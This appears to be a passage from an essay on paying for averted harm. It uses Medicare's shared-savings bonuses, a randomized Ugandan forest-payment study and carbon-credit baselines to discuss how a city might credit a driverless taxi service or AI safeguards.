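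Results in American health care have been more mixed. Since 2012, the Medicare Shared Savings Program has let groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the savings when their elderly patients cost the government less than a benchmark, originally based on those patients' past costs. In 2015, the groups' patients cost $429 million less in total than the benchmarks, but Medicare paid the groups $645 million in bonuses, so by its own measure it lost $216 million.

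Medicare could pay out more than it saved because most groups shared in savings but not in losses. If two groups change nothing, one might by luck spend $1 million less than its benchmark and the other $1 million more. Medicare would then pay the first group $500,000, half its apparent savings, and collect nothing from the second. A reward program can therefore lose money even if its baselines are right on average, unless companies also pay when they do worse than their baselines. Medicare limited such payments by ignoring small savings, and later moved more groups into contracts under which they could owe money.

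The benchmarks may also have hidden real savings. *Medicare Spending after 3 Years of the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (McWilliams et al., 2018) compared the groups' patients with other patients in the same areas. It found that groups run by doctors saved Medicare $256 million in 2015 after bonuses, while bonuses used up the savings of groups that included hospitals. Baselines are therefore not always inflated, and one set too low can make a useful programme look like a failure.

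Selection makes the Medicare program's savings hard to interpret, because doctors chose whether to join and could leave. *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit* (Markovitz et al., 2019) found that doctors with the most expensive patients were about twice as likely to leave as typical doctors, and found no savings after adjusting for this. McWilliams and colleagues later argued that selection explained little of the early savings. An AI company could also select its cases, by running taxis only on the safest streets or steering its most troubled users to a competitor.

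The programme also penalised past success. Medicare periodically recalculated the benchmarks from recent spending, so a group that had cut its costs got a lower benchmark and had to cut them again to earn another bonus. If the city did the same with the driving service, it would lower the baseline from ten injuries to two after seeing only two. The payments would stop, although the cars would still be preventing eight injuries. Without a credit the service loses $1 million a year, so it would close and the taxis would return. A company that expected the reset might also delay safety improvements until afterwards.

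Medicare now adds part of a provider group's earlier savings back into its new benchmark. Never updating a baseline would also be a mistake, because human-driven cars get safer over time. A city that kept its 2026 baseline would be paying in 2045 for averting injuries that only the taxis of 2026 would have caused.

### Better baselines

Choosing at random where to start a program gives the most trustworthy baseline. Jayachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for Carbon*, studied 121 villages in Uganda. In a randomly chosen half, forest owners were offered money not to cut down trees. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The loss in the other villages served as the estimate of what would have happened without the offer, so nobody had to predict deforestation.

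A city could similarly let the driving service open in a randomly chosen half of its neighbourhoods. The taxis would injure about five people a year in one half, and the AI cars would injure about one in the other. It would take about two years for the difference to be clearly larger than chance. In that time, the taxis would injure about eight more people than AI cars would have on the same streets. The comparison would also be less reliable because cars cross neighbourhood boundaries and taxi drivers who lose business to the AI cars may move to the other half. The method has a smaller downside for a company releasing a new chatbot safeguard to some users before others, since it would probably release the safeguard in stages anyway. The method cannot measure harm averted from disasters that happen once a century.

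Where randomisation isn't possible, the payer can at least prevent the developer from choosing the baseline. Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, adopted a method in 2023 under which it supplies the deforestation estimates for a whole region and divides them among projects. Project developers can no longer pick a flattering comparison, although Verra still earns fees when projects issue credits. For driverless cars, a transport agency could publish injury rates by neighbourhood and hour before any company applied for payment.

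A simpler method is discounting, in which a city could pay only for the harm that a company had almost certainly averted. At the cautious end of the IIHS confidence interval, Waymo averted 68% of injury crashes instead of 81%, so it would lose about a sixth of its credit. That seems a reasonable reduction to guard against rewarding luck. But a confidence interval doesn't account for error from a bad baseline, and no ordinary discount would have fixed credits that were 16 times too large.

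Heavily discounting claims of averted harm can increase the share that are false. Suppose half of all projects avert $1 million in harm at a cost of $700,000, and the other half avert nothing and cost nothing, but the payer can't tell them apart. If it pays $500,000 for each claim of $1 million, the real projects lose money, so they drop out and only the fake ones keep applying.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

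In a 2024 online discussion of who should pay for harm done with guns or AI, some participants doubted that anyone should put a price on such things. They argued that if a gun shop had to pay for every shooting with a gun it sold, guns would cost too much, because nobody would pay the shop for the crimes its guns deterred. A government could reward someone who shot a mass killer, but it would have to guess how many people that person had saved. It would never notice someone whose presence deterred a killer, or a good role model who turned a teenager away from violence years earlier.

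On this view, pricing only the visible effects of an activity can be worse than pricing none of them if the hidden effects are larger and opposite. This happens when strict liability is applied to the AI driving service, because a court can identify the two people the service injured but not the ten it spared.

A proponent of such payments replied that an effect should not be treated as zero just because it is hard to measure. There is no reason to expect unpriced benefits and harms to be about equal, so it is better to estimate them and pay accordingly, as governments already do when they subsidise industries for benefits the market ignores. The sceptics answered that people would game the payments, and that hard-to-measure benefits would in practice be left out. The proponent conceded that governments often have little incentive to find the right number, but thought this mattered less when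 a technology could do a great deal of harm.

How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. The driving service needs only $1 million a year to break even, so a city that thought the service averted between $3 million and $15 million in harm could safely pay that amount without a more precise estimate. Deciding whether to pay for a $600,000 alarm that spares one bystander takes a much better estimate. For the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, the estimate depends so much on the choice of baseline that the government can't use it to determine whether it owes the companies money.
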